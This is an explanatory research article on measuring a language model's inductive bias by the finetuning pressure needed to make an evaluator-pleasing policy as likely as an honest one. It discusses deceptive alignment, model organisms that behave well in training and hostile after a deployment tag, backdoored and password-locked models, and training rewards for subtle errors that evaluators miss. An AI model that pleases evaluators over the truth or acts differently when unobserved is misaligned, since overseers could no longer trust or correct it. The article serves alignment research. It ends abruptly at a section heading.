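# Measuring a model's inductive bias by the finetuning pressure needed to teach it a disfavored policy

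## Why training data do not settle which policy a model learns

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to adopt one rule over another when both fit the training data. Every machine learning system has such a tendency, because a finite set of examples does not determine how to treat cases outside it. This matters in practice for language models, which developers train on questions whose answers people can check and then use on questions whose answers nobody can check. The kind of answer they get to the uncheckable questions depends on the model's inductive bias. A 2023 proposal would measure this bias by adding an incentive for the rule the model tends not to adopt and finding how large the incentive must be before training is equally likely to produce either rule.

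### Finetuning and policies

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Finetuning then trains the model further, on far less data, to shape it for a particular use.

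One way to finetune a model is to train it on demonstrations, which is called supervised finetuning. The developers collect questions with reference answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In the standard formula, given in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), the algorithm minimizes the average loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer y for question x. With natural logarithms, the loss on a question is 2.3 if the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 if the probability is 0.5.

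Finetuning by reward, or reinforcement learning, needs no reference answer. The model produces its own answers, a grader gives each one a score r(x, y), and the algorithm raises the average score by making high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the result, or a second model that predicts which answers people would like. The reward grades only the answers the model happens to produce and, unlike a demonstration, does not show what the answer should have been.

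Both methods change the model's policy. Lambert defines a policy in reinforcement learning as assigning a probability to every possible action in every state the learner might meet. His simplest example is a thermostat set to 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

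A policy also covers states that never came up in training. Suppose the room never fell below 40 degrees while the thermostat was learning. "Turn on below 70" and "turn on between 40 and 70, but stay off when colder" would have earned the same reward, and nobody would notice a difference until the room fell below 40. This report uses "policy" to mean a rule for behaving that a trained model follows across situations, including ones absent from its training.

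### Two rules that fit the same examples

The standard illustration comes from the psychology of categories. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses objects that differ in shape and color, with invented names that no learner can know beforehand. The learner sees a green diamond labeled "dax" and a purple circle labeled "fep", and must then name a green circle. A learner that classifies by color will call it a dax, while one that classifies by shape will call it a fep.

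Both rules get both training examples right. Adding a thousand more green diamonds and purple circles would not help, because both rules get those right too. The training data lack an object on which the rules disagree, such as a purple diamond labeled "fep", which the color rule gets right and the shape rule gets wrong. A labeled object like this is a disambiguating example.

When the training examples fit both a shape rule and a color rule, the choice between them has to come from the learner. People have a well-known tendency to go by shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect them to call the green circle a fep. Another learner might go by color after seeing the same two objects. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances."

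Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, distinguishes inductive bias from statistical bias. Statistical bias is the gap between the truth and a learning method's average prediction, so it depends on what the truth is. A method that can only draw straight lines has little statistical bias when the true relation is a line and a lot when it is a curve. Inductive bias is a disposition to favor one kind of hypothesis over another, so the method's inductive bias is the same in both cases. An inductive bias is not necessarily a fault, because a learner without one could not generalize at all.

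Learners can also differ in how they use examples, not only in which feature they favor. Dasgupta and colleagues contrast a learner that looks for the simplest rule with one that compares each new object to the objects it has stored. The first learner can use the purple diamond to rule out shape as a predictor of the label, so it classifies the green circle as a dax. The purple diamond does not affect the second learner's choice, because it shares neither shape nor color with the green circle. The green circle still matches one stored dax in color and one stored fep in shape, so the comparison favors neither label. An example that rules out a hypothesis may therefore leave a particular learner's behavior unchanged.

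In AI safety, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses the same illustration of objects with swapped colors to argue that two rules can do equally well in training, and that inductive bias then determines which of them gradient descent finds. Gradient descent adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to lower its loss. For a finetuned language model, "the learner" means the pretrained model, the finetuning algorithm and the settings that the developers chose, taken together. Changing any of these may change the inductive bias.

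### The honest policy and the evaluator-pleasing policy

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the two policies that matter most for what follows in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose that a developer trains an AI system to do some job, such as trading stocks, and also to answer questions about the world. To train the question answering, the developer picks only questions that people can answer reliably and finetunes the system on their answers. The developer hopes that the system will then report whatever information it uses. For example, if it bought a stock because it predicted a merger, it should report the predicted merger when asked.

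Christiano's "intended policy" is to answer honestly and as well as the system can. His "instrumental policy" is to predict what a human would answer or, more broadly, to do whatever scores well. Other writers call the second policy sycophantic. The terms here will be the honest policy, which answers every question as well as the model can whether or not an evaluator could check the answer, and the evaluator-pleasing policy, which gives the answer that the evaluator would approve, including the evaluator's own mistakes. (The 2023 proposal imagines the evaluator as a seventh grader marking math problems.)

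The honest policy and the evaluator-pleasing policy give the same answers to questions the evaluator would get right, so on a thousand such questions with correct labels, they earn the same score. Suppose instead that the evaluator would get three of the thousand wrong. If the labels come from an answer key, the honest policy scores 1,000 and the evaluator-pleasing policy 997, and if they come from the evaluator, the scores are reversed. Three examples in a thousand are enough to break the tie, and the source of the labels determines which policy they favor. The whole comparison therefore depends on correct labels.

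*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which two policies fit the training data equally well. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each course of action it might take, and a component called the reporter answers people's questions about what is happening. People can label only the scenes they fully understand, so the reporter trains on those. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts into human terms what the prediction model has inferred about the vault. It could also learn to be a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Both behave identically on the training set and so have identical loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

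The human simulator and the direct translator can give different answers when the camera is wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in place. The picture is the same in both worlds, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator can report the theft.

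In practice, two policies rarely fit the training data equally well. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words, and that demonstrations contain the words a human happened to choose. A policy that predicts the human will match those words better, and so get a slightly lower loss, even when every label is true. Christiano agreed that some device was necessary. He suggested training on judgments that one answer is unambiguously worse than another, so that a policy isn't penalized for wording alone, though he thought this still left many problems. Equal fit is therefore an assumption about a training set, and researchers have to check it before drawing conclusions from which policy the model learns.

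If the two policies do fit the training data equally well, there are arguments on both sides about which one the model will learn. One argument for the honest policy is that there may be a simple way to translate what the model represents into plain language, and simple things are easier to learn. Christiano's impression was that many of the researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect this. An argument against it is that a model that already has to predict people can use the same machinery to predict their answers, but would have to learn to translate from scratch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds that in reinforcement learning, a model that tracks its grader will earn high reward under almost any reward function, so longer training on many different tasks may favor tracking the grader. None of these arguments about inductive bias is quantitative.

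Additional reward also does not settle which of two equally rewarded policies a model learns. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies in adjustable shares. Under reinforcement learning, the share of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for best, whichever began with the larger share pulls further ahead. That policy may still behave very differently from the other, and much worse, on tasks outside the training set.

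This matters because people cannot always add the missing disambiguating examples. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* sorts questions by how hard they are to check: those people can answer quickly, those they can answer only with careful thought, those on which careful people make mistakes that a really thorough analysis would catch, and those humans never get right. Any label for a question of the last kind will be the evaluator's mistake, so training on it would reward the evaluator-pleasing policy. If developers leave such questions out, only the inductive bias determines how the model answers them. Grading the answers afterwards would not reveal which policy the model learned, because the evaluator would mark the evaluator-pleasing answers as correct.

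### Two meanings of "prior", and a unit for odds

How strongly a learner leans toward one policy is a question about probabilities, and the literature uses the word "prior" for two different ones.

The first is a probability over the outcomes of training. Suppose we finetune one pretrained model many times on the same easy questions, changing the random seed and data order each time, with no added incentive for either policy. If on average 999 of every 1,000 runs end in the honest policy and one ends in the evaluator-pleasing policy, the odds are 999 to 1. In this report, "prior odds" always means how many times more likely training is to produce the favored policy than the disfavored one.

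The second kind of prior is a single model's probability distribution over answers before finetuning. Lambert uses the word this way when he calls the pretrained model a "strong prior". Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model's probabilities as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the ideal result of finetuning as the updated distribution. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute this prior for a given answer without training anything.

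The two priors can differ widely. Suppose a pretrained model answers a hard question honestly with probability 0.8 and gives the evaluator's mistake with probability 0.2. All the imagined runs start from this model, but its 4 to 1 odds are not enough to predict how many runs will end in each policy. Finetuning on easy questions might make nearly all of them honest, or make nearly all of them repeat the evaluator's mistakes. The probability of one answer also differs from the probability of a policy. If the model answers ten such questions independently, all ten answers will be honest only about 11% of the time. Inferring one prior from the other requires an argument about how training works.

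Odds as lopsided as 999 to 1 are easier to handle as logarithms. If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Odds of 999 to 1 are log odds of about 6.9. The unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. On this scale, even odds are zero, and influences that multiply the odds add up.

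## The proposal and the dispute it came from

The idea of measuring an inductive bias by finetuning against it comes from a comment thread. In August 2023, Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and colleagues published the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which urged researchers to deliberately build AI models with dangerous faults and study them. One reader objected that building a fault into a model reveals little about whether it would arise by itself. While defending this kind of research, another reader proposed two experiments and the measure.

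### Judging a failure by the steering it takes

In biology, a model organism is an animal, such as a mouse, that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments meant for people. Hubinger explained the borrowed term in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). He granted that many results in mice do not carry over to humans and said the same is true of AI models.

The "disease" here is a model that behaves well while people train and watch it, and badly afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that there was almost no strong empirical evidence of such failures. They thought this was partly because failing this way requires several abilities at once, such as recognizing that it is in training and reasoning about how to deceive. They planned to produce each ability separately, giving the model as much help as it needed, and to combine them later.

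One of their suggested tests gives the model a lot of this help. Every training conversation opens with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them. The prompt also identifies the tags that mark training and deployment, and the model can reason in a scratchpad that the grader never sees. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that look helpful, harmless and honest. After training, the researchers switch to the deployment tag and check whether the model now pursues the goal in its instructions.

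The researchers give this model a bad goal, tell it that it is in training, and provide a signal for when training is over. The post calls this help "spoonfeeding", and the plan was to start with a lot of it and gradually reduce it. In a later version, for example, the model would have to work out for itself whether it was in deployment. It might do so by noticing real people's health records in its input, since privacy concerns would probably have kept such records out of the training data.

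Hubinger and colleagues hoped to judge how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce it. They described four degrees of realism:

1. The model is capable of the behavior when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to behave that way.
2. The behavior emerges in a training setup that makes it unusually likely, for instance because a way of cheating is easy to find.
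3. The behavior emerges in training fairly similar to what developers use for ordinary assistants.
4. The behavior emerges even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. They might penalize cheating, for example, and find that the model has learned to refrain only when they would catch it.

An experiment at the first degree shows only that the behavior is possible, while one at the fourth is evidence about how likely the behavior is when developers are actively trying to avoid it. According to the post, alignment is easier than researchers had expected if they find it very hard to create these faulty models, and problems are more common than they had expected if they find it easy.

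This already resembles the later proposal, but the four degrees are only an ordering. A failure that needs both a scratchpad and a deployment tag is further from occurring on its own than one that needs just the tag. But it is not obvious how to compare a failure that needs only the scratchpad with one that needs only the tag, because the two have no common unit. However, researchers can count one of the factors whose effects Hubinger and colleagues wanted to chart, which is how many times training rewards the wrong behavior rather than the right one.

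### The objection to spoonfeeding

The critic in the comments liked the post and thought the work might produce useful, frightening demonstrations, but doubted that it would teach much about deception. They thought the main thing to learn was how deceptive models can arise when nobody has trained or instructed them to deceive, and that spoonfeeding destroys most of the evidence about this. They expected the measurable deception to disappear as researchers reduced the spoonfeeding toward zero.

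The critic drew a comparison with a bigram table, one of the simplest language models. For each word, the table lists how often every other word comes next, and it produces text by looking up the last word and sampling the next one from those counts. If the table is built from transcripts in which friendly words follow the training tag and hostile words follow the deployment tag, it will produce friendly text after the training tag and hostile text after the deployment tag. This is the same pattern of behavior as that of a model that deceives its trainers, though the table contains only counts of word pairs.

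The critic aimed this comparison at context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a certain prompt as it would have behaved with it. The post suggests using this technique to build the earlier test's instructions into the model. The critic said that if researchers tell a model clearly whether it is in training or deployment and then distill the resulting behavior, they might as well distill it into a bigram table and learn about the "deceptiveness of bigram tables."

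Researchers also want to know when training removes a bad behavior and when it leaves the behavior in place. The critic's second complaint was that they could learn this with less effort from backdoored and password-locked models. A backdoored model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. A password-locked model, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* explains, behaves as though it lacks some capability unless the prompt contains a password. The critic thought the inductive biases of these models were probably closer to those of a truly deceptive model than the biases of a model with a secret scratchpad for planning a rebellion. A truly deceptive model would have no such scratchpad, unless it could hide messages to itself in its ordinary output.

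### The seventh grader

The commenter who proposed the measure had a different view of the experiments' purpose. In the reply, they treated the experiments as partly a test of how favorable inductive biases are to getting an aligned model under a fixed "oversight scheme". An oversight scheme specifies how smart the evaluators are, how broad the finetuning data are, whether the developers keep only examples whose labels they are confident about, and whether they try to trick the model into thinking it is in deployment. On this view, a measured bias applies to a model under a particular scheme, so a developer who changes the scheme has to measure again.

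In the proposer's example, developers finetune GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on very easy math problems, all with correct answers. The proposer guessed that GPT-4 was probably smart enough to carry out either of two policies. The honest policy is to answer math questions as well as possible. The evaluator-pleasing policy is to answer them the way a seventh grader would, including making mistakes on harder problems.

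Both policies give 48 for 12 × 4, but they can differ on a harder problem, such as expanding (x + 3)². The correct answer is x² + 6x + 9, but a seventh grader might square each term separately and write x² + 9.

A developer could estimate how likely the evaluator-pleasing policy is by finetuning the model many times and counting how often that policy appears. The proposer objected that it would be very expensive to tell a probability of 0% from one of 0.01% this way, a difference "we really care about". If the probability were 0.01%, a thousand runs would all end in the honest policy about 90% of the time, and the developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one exception. The proposer therefore suggested two experiments that change the incentives instead of only repeating the training.

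### Rewarding errors that the evaluator would miss

In one experiment, the researchers keep the easy problems and add a training reward for introducing subtle errors that a seventh grader couldn't catch. This reward pushes the model toward the evaluator-pleasing policy, and the experiment tests whether the model learns it.

If it does not, the proposer would count this as strong evidence that either inductive biases are very favorable in this setting or GPT-4 was not smart enough to carry out the evaluator-pleasing policy. If it does, the proposer would count this as only weak evidence against relying on easy-to-hard generalization, where a model trained on easy, checkable problems goes on to answer harder ones honestly. The concern was with models smart enough to deceive the people who oversee them.

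So a failure to learn the disfavored policy is strong evidence, while success is weak evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers are unsure whether a learner's bias toward honesty is strong or slight, and they use a very large reward for errors. Then 90% of runs might learn the evaluator-pleasing policy even if the bias is strong, and 99% if it is slight. A run that learns the policy multiplies the odds of a slight bias by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), while a run that stays honest multiplies the odds of a strong bias by 10 (0.10 divided by 0.01).

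A small reward can reverse the asymmetry. Perhaps only 1% of runs would learn the evaluator-pleasing policy if the bias is strong, and 50% if it is slight. A run that learns the policy would then multiply the odds of a slight bias by 50, while a run that stays honest would multiply the odds of a strong bias by only about 2. The proposer's ranking of the outcomes therefore holds only for a large reward, and the comment does not specify a size. A result from this experiment means little unless the researchers also report how large the reward for errors was.

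Very easy problems with correct labels leave almost no room for errors that a seventh grader would overlook, so the extra reward has to apply mainly to harder problems. The advantage of a made-up seventh-grade evaluator is that the researchers know more mathematics than a seventh grader, so they can grade the harder problems and see mistakes that the evaluator would approve.

Another difficulty is that a seventh grader would miss some errors that a seventh grader would not make. The answer x² + 9 is an error a seventh grader would both make and miss. A seventh grader would also miss a wrong sign in a calculus proof, but no seventh grader would have written the proof. A model could collect the extra reward by planting errors like the wrong sign, and it would then be following neither of the two policies in the example. To find out which policy a run has learned, the researchers would have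 to compare its answers with those seventh graders actually give.

The proposer was less sure about context distillation. In an edit to the reply, they agreed with the critic that it was "a bit too conservative", since demonstrating the behavior to GPT-4 basically checks only whether it can implement the evaluator-pleasing policy. They thought it might still be a good first step. It would be useful here because if GPT-4 can learn the policy from demonstrations, a later failure to learn it from the reward is less likely to be due to a lack of ability.

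### Rewarding runs that generalize differently

In the other experiment, the researchers finetune the model several times on the same easy problems. They reward each later run for generalizing differently from the models they trained before, without naming a policy it should learn. If the first model answers hard problems honestly, the second gets extra reward for answering them in some other way, and the third for differing from both.

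One simple form of the incentive subtracts λ × m/(k − 1) from the reward for each answer to a hard problem in run k, where m is the number of earlier runs that gave the same answer and λ sets the strength of the incentive. In the fourth run, with λ at 0.6, an answer that matches two of the three earlier runs reduces the reward by 0.4. Computing this penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares one model's output with another's.

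The proposer considered both outcomes of this experiment more informative than those of the experiment that rewards errors. If no run learns the evaluator-pleasing policy, the proposer would take that as "very strong evidence" that inductive biases are favorable. If some run does learn it, the proposer would take that as "pretty strong" evidence that developers will sometimes get evaluator-pleasing models in practice. The proposer does not explain why learning the policy would be stronger evidence in this experiment. A plausible reason is that the model arrived at this policy, out of all the ways to differ from an honest model, without having it described or being rewarded for it specifically.

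In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn had already developed a way to make models disagree, for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. Their method trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction and must fit the labeled examples. On unlabeled examples from a wider range of cases, the training also penalizes each pair of heads for their mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.

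For two heads with predictions a and b, the mutual information is the sum over all pairs of labels of p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]. In the earlier illustration, a green diamond was labeled "dax" and a purple circle was labeled "fep". Suppose there are also unlabeled objects, with equal numbers of green diamonds, green circles, purple diamonds and purple circles. If both heads classify these by color, each prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If one head classifies by color and the other by shape, they agree on half of the objects, so their predictions are independent and the mutual information is zero. Penalizing mutual information therefore pushes the heads toward the two rules that the labeled examples left open.

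A head could also bring its mutual information with the others to zero by classifying every unlabeled object as a dax. Lee and colleagues prevent this with another term that keeps the overall proportions of a head's predictions close to a chosen distribution, such as that of the training labels.

In one of Lee and colleagues' demonstrations, the examples are points on a plane. The labeled points lie in two opposite quadrants, with one label in each, so either coordinate is enough to predict the label. The unlabeled points come from all four quadrants. Two heads trained this way learned nearly perpendicular boundaries, one relying on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical. A few extra labels are then enough to select the desired head. They also used the method on image and text classification, where they found heads that relied on the more robust features of the data.

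Their heads train together, but the proposed experiment does its runs one after another, so each run has to differ from earlier models that no longer change. A more important difference is that a language model writes free text. Two classifiers agree when they choose the same label, but a language model could avoid matching an earlier run by giving the same solution in French. The proposer acknowledged that the strength of the evidence may depend on how the researchers decide when two answers are "the same".

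Even with numerical answers, rewarding any disagreement with the first run can favor policies other than the evaluator-pleasing one. Suppose the first run answers 100 hard problems correctly, and a seventh grader would get 30 of them right. A second run that adopts the evaluator-pleasing policy will differ from the first on 70 problems. A run that adds one to every correct answer will differ on all 100 and so receive more reward. If many rounds of training produce only oddities like this, the researchers have learned less about the evaluator-pleasing policy than "very strong evidence" suggests, because the reward favored the oddities over that policy.

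Mutual information avoids this problem. Anyone who knows the first run's answer can work out the second's by adding one, so a penalty on mutual information would treat the two runs as copies. But it is much harder to compute for free-text answers than for a pair of labels, because the same idea can be worded in so many ways.

The proposer said in a later comment that they may have gotten the idea for this experiment secondhand from another researcher. The critic was already working on problems like the seventh-grade example and had discussed at length a similar scheme for evaluating oversight.

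### Prior odds as a measure of pressure

The critic answered that such experiments reveal whether a model has the dangerous capability to please its evaluator, and how much bad behavior can get past a given finetuning set. The critic considered both important, but said neither is an inductive bias toward wanting to take over. The critic thought it would be extremely tricky to measure how much AI systems "want to" do something, as opposed to doing it because they "have to", and expected very little signal from experiments like the one with the seventh grader.

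The disagreement was partly about the term "model organism", which the critic had taken to cover only catastrophic failures, such as an AI system that seizes control of its own reward. The proposer pointed to a milder example in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, in which an evaluator prefers short answers and knows no Spanish. A model asked to translate a text into Spanish might produce a translation that is shorter but wrong. The proposer thought current models were borderline smart enough to do easy versions of this, and was excited about experiments that train models to do it.

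The critic then agreed with most of what the proposer had said, and said the complaint about spoonfeeding applied to the experiments in the post but not to those in the reply. They still thought that experiments with any spoonfeeding are not very informative about what a model does without it. In a later review of the post, one of its early commenters wrote that this class of experiment had proved very fruitful, and that in their first comment they had somewhat misunderstood what the post meant by model organisms.

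The proposer stated the general idea in reply to the critic's point about wanting. It concerns two policies, A and B, where B has the small prior probability. The proposer wrote that the prior odds of learning A rather than B, P(A)/P(B), feel like a quantitative measure of how strongly one must explicitly optimize for B to make it as likely as A after finetuning. In the example, A is the honest policy, B is the evaluator-pleasing policy, and the optimization for B is the extra reward for errors.

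If this is right, researchers could avoid the 30,000 runs, because they would no longer have to wait for an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 runs. They could raise the reward for errors until about half of the runs ended in the evaluator-pleasing policy. A few dozen runs at each reward level would be enough to find that point roughly. They would then infer the prior odds from the reward at that point, called the break-even pressure. The method would also replace a yes-or-no result, whose meaning depends on an arbitrary choice of reward, with a quantity that researchers could compare across models and oversight schemes.

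The proposer called this an intuition and gave no derivation. They thought it was legitimate to incentivize an unlikely policy and see whether the attempt fails, but admitted to being somewhat confused about this. They didn't give a unit for measuring optimization or say how increasing the reward changes the odds that training can overcome. If training could just overcome odds of 100 to 1 against a policy, for example, doubling the reward might let it overcome odds of 200 to 1 or 10,000 to 1.

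## When break-even pressure equals the prior odds

If training selects policies the way Bayes' rule updates probabilities, the break-even pressure in nats equals the natural logarithm of the prior odds. This gives the proposal the unit and the conversion rule it lacked.

### From Bayes' rule to the break-even point

Bayes' rule describes how evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the evidence. Here the hypotheses are the favored policy A and the disfavored policy B, and the evidence D is the set of examples that researchers add to the training data. If training follows the rule, then

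P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

P(A) and P(B) are the shares of training runs that end in each policy when nothing extra rewards B. P(A | D) and P(B | D) are the shares after the researchers add D. We could in principle measure all four shares, so the equation is a testable claim about training. P(D | A) is the probability that a model following A would give the labels in D, and P(D | B) is the corresponding probability for B.

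Easy problems drop out of the calculation. Both policies give the label 48 for 12 × 4 with the same probability, so the problem multiplies the odds by one. A disambiguating example does not drop out. If a model following B would square (x + 3) and write x² + 9 with probability p_B, and a model following A would do so with probability p_A, then an example with that label is worth ln(p_B / p_A) nats to B. The worths of independent examples add up, and their total is the pressure Δ. The last factor in the equation is then exp(−Δ), which gives

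P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × exp(−Δ).

At the break-even point both policies are equally likely, so the left side is one. Solving for the pressure gives

Δ* = ln[P(A) / P(B)].

Doubling the finetuning pressure squares the prior odds that training can overcome, because each additional unit of pressure multiplies those odds by the same factor. If some amount of pressure just overcomes odds of 100 to 1, twice as much overcomes odds of 10,000 to 1.

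### A policy that one run in 10,000 learns

Suppose P(B) is 0.0001, the 0.01% that the proposer worried about. The prior odds against B are 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999 to 1, and their logarithm is 9.21 nats. If each disambiguating example adds 0.05 nats of evidence for B, it multiplies the odds in favor of B by about 1.05. Dividing 9.21 by 0.05 gives 184.2, so B becomes the more likely outcome at the 185th example.

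| Added examples | Pressure (nats) | Odds of A to B | Runs that end in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 5 | 67 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 140 | 7 | 9.1 to 1 | 9.9% |
| 160 | 8 | 3.4 to 1 | 23% |
| 180 | 9 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.45 to 1 | 69% |
| 220 | 11 | 0.17 to 1 | 86% |

Without added pressure, researchers would need 29,956 runs for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once. They could instead do 50 runs at each of the last five pressure levels in the table, 250 in all, and see both policies many times at every level.

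The value of 0.05 nats per example is an illustration, and applying Bayes' rule literally would give a much larger number. An honest model that knows algebra almost never writes x² + 9. If A gives that label with probability 0.01 and B gives it with probability 0.9, each example shifts the log-odds toward B by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, and three examples are enough to make B the likelier policy. If a real model needed 185 examples, each would be shifting the log-odds by about a ninetieth of that amount. Researchers therefore can't tell how much an example will shift the odds just by looking at it.

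### Predicting the effect of an evaluator's mistakes

Developers would not add such examples on purpose, but evaluators make mistakes, and some will favor the evaluator-pleasing policy, B. Suppose a finetuning set contains 100 of these examples, each favoring B by 0.05 nats. Together they favor B by 5 nats, which lowers the odds against B from 9,999:1 to about 67:1 and raises P(B) from 0.01% to about 1.5%.

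The same 100 mistakes would affect a learner with a weaker bias much more. If the prior odds were only 99 to 1, the same 5 nats would raise P(B) from 1% to 60%. A developer who knows only that both learners are honest without added pressure can't tell them apart.

A developer can also run the calculation in reverse to find how many labeling mistakes are tolerable. To keep P(B) below 0.1%, the odds against B have to stay above 999 to 1. If they start at 9,999 to 1, they can fall by up to 2.3 nats, or 46 mistakes. The developer could then decide whether to pay for more careful labeling.

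Both calculations assume that a real mistake counts as much as one of the researchers' added examples. Some mistakes will count for less. An evaluator who types 84 instead of 48 produces a wrong label, but not one that a policy of imitating seventh graders would predict.

### Fitting a line to find the units

Taking logarithms of the formula and turning the odds around gives

ln[P(B | D) / P(A | D)] = −ln[P(A) / P(B)] + Δ.

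A plot of the log odds of B against the pressure should therefore be a straight line with a slope of one. The line crosses zero at the break-even pressure, and its height at zero pressure is minus the logarithm of the prior odds. To estimate the line, researchers finetune many times at each of several pressure levels, count how many runs end in each policy, and fit a logistic regression.

A single pressure level near break-even would be enough to estimate Δ* roughly, but measuring the slope takes several. Suppose the researchers believe that each example is worth 0.05 nats when it is really worth 0.025. They will find break-even at 369 examples and record a pressure of 18.4 nats, which corresponds to prior odds of about 100 million to 1 instead of the true 9,999 to 1. The error shows up as a slope of 0.5, because each nat they think they are adding moves the log odds by only half a nat. Multiplying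 the recorded 18.4 nats by the slope gives the correct value of 9.2.

Having to estimate the slope makes the prior odds much less certain, however. Suppose the 250 runs above produce the expected counts. If the researchers already know the slope, a 95% confidence interval for the prior odds runs from about 7,400 to 1 to about 13,500 to 1. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, the interval widens to between roughly 1,000 to 1 and 100,000 to 1. All the runs lie between 7 and 11 nats, so extending the line back to zero magnifies any error in the slope. In both cases they know the break-even point itself to within about six examples.

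Statisticians meet the same problem when they update probabilities with a loss that is not derived from a probability model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the usual remedy, a learning rate η that scales the influence of the data. If one candidate's loss on the data is lower by ε, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of exp(ηε). Setting η to one gives standard Bayesian inference when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, and setting it to zero leaves the odds unchanged.

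McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that an update of this form matches ordinary Bayesian inference only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. For any other loss, probability theory does not determine η, so someone has to calibrate it. A reward for subtle errors is a score the researchers invented, so they have to fit a slope to convert it to nats.

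### When the line bends

Giving every example the same weight is a further assumption, and there is evidence against it from a related problem. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how much pressure makes a model adopt a persona it would normally avoid, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They put up to 128 example answers in the model's prompt rather than finetuning it, and they also steered it by adding a vector associated with the persona to its internal activations. They asked the model whether it would make a given statement, so they could read the probability of "yes" or "no" directly from its output.

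Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

b + a·m + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and the remaining letters are constants that they fitted to the data. With an unlikely persona, b is negative. The persona breaks even when the sum is zero, which happens at N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)) examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's break-even points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Steering and examples added up on the log-odds scale, as the Bayesian account requires.

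In this formula, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones whenever α lies between zero and one, so a straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, and researchers find break-even at 185 examples, where each additional example adds 0.05 nats. Assuming that every earlier example added the same amount gives a total of about 9.2 nats. The true total is twice that because the early examples added more, so the true prior odds are the square of the estimated odds. The effect of steering was close to linear only at moderate strengths and tapered off beyond them.

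Other measures of pressure depart even further from a linear relation to the log prior odds. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning produces a model that reasons about how to get reward. Training on more environments (kinds of task) can offset a lower initial probability of such reasoning. On a log-log plot, the boundary between training that produces this reasoning and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor. If every environment were worth a fixed number of nats, each tenfold drop would instead add the same number of environments. The number of environments therefore measures pressure in the toy model, but it isn't proportional to nats.

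Even in a perfectly Bayesian neural network, each example might not count as a fixed amount of evidence. A policy corresponds to a whole region of possible parameter settings, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares such regions by their free energy, which is approximately nL + λ ln n + c, where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss of the region's best setting, λ measures the region's complexity, and c is a constant that includes the prior. The region with lower free energy is more probable.

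Because of the complexity term, easy examples still affect the odds slightly. Suppose both policies fit the easy problems equally well and λ is larger by one for B. Going from 1,000 easy problems to 2,000 then shifts the odds toward A by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about the same as 14 disambiguating examples at 0.05 nats each. The approximation is reliable only for large n, and how large n must be is an empirical question. Still, this effect is a reason to keep the easy problems fixed while varying the pressure.

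### The formula for rewards with a KL penalty

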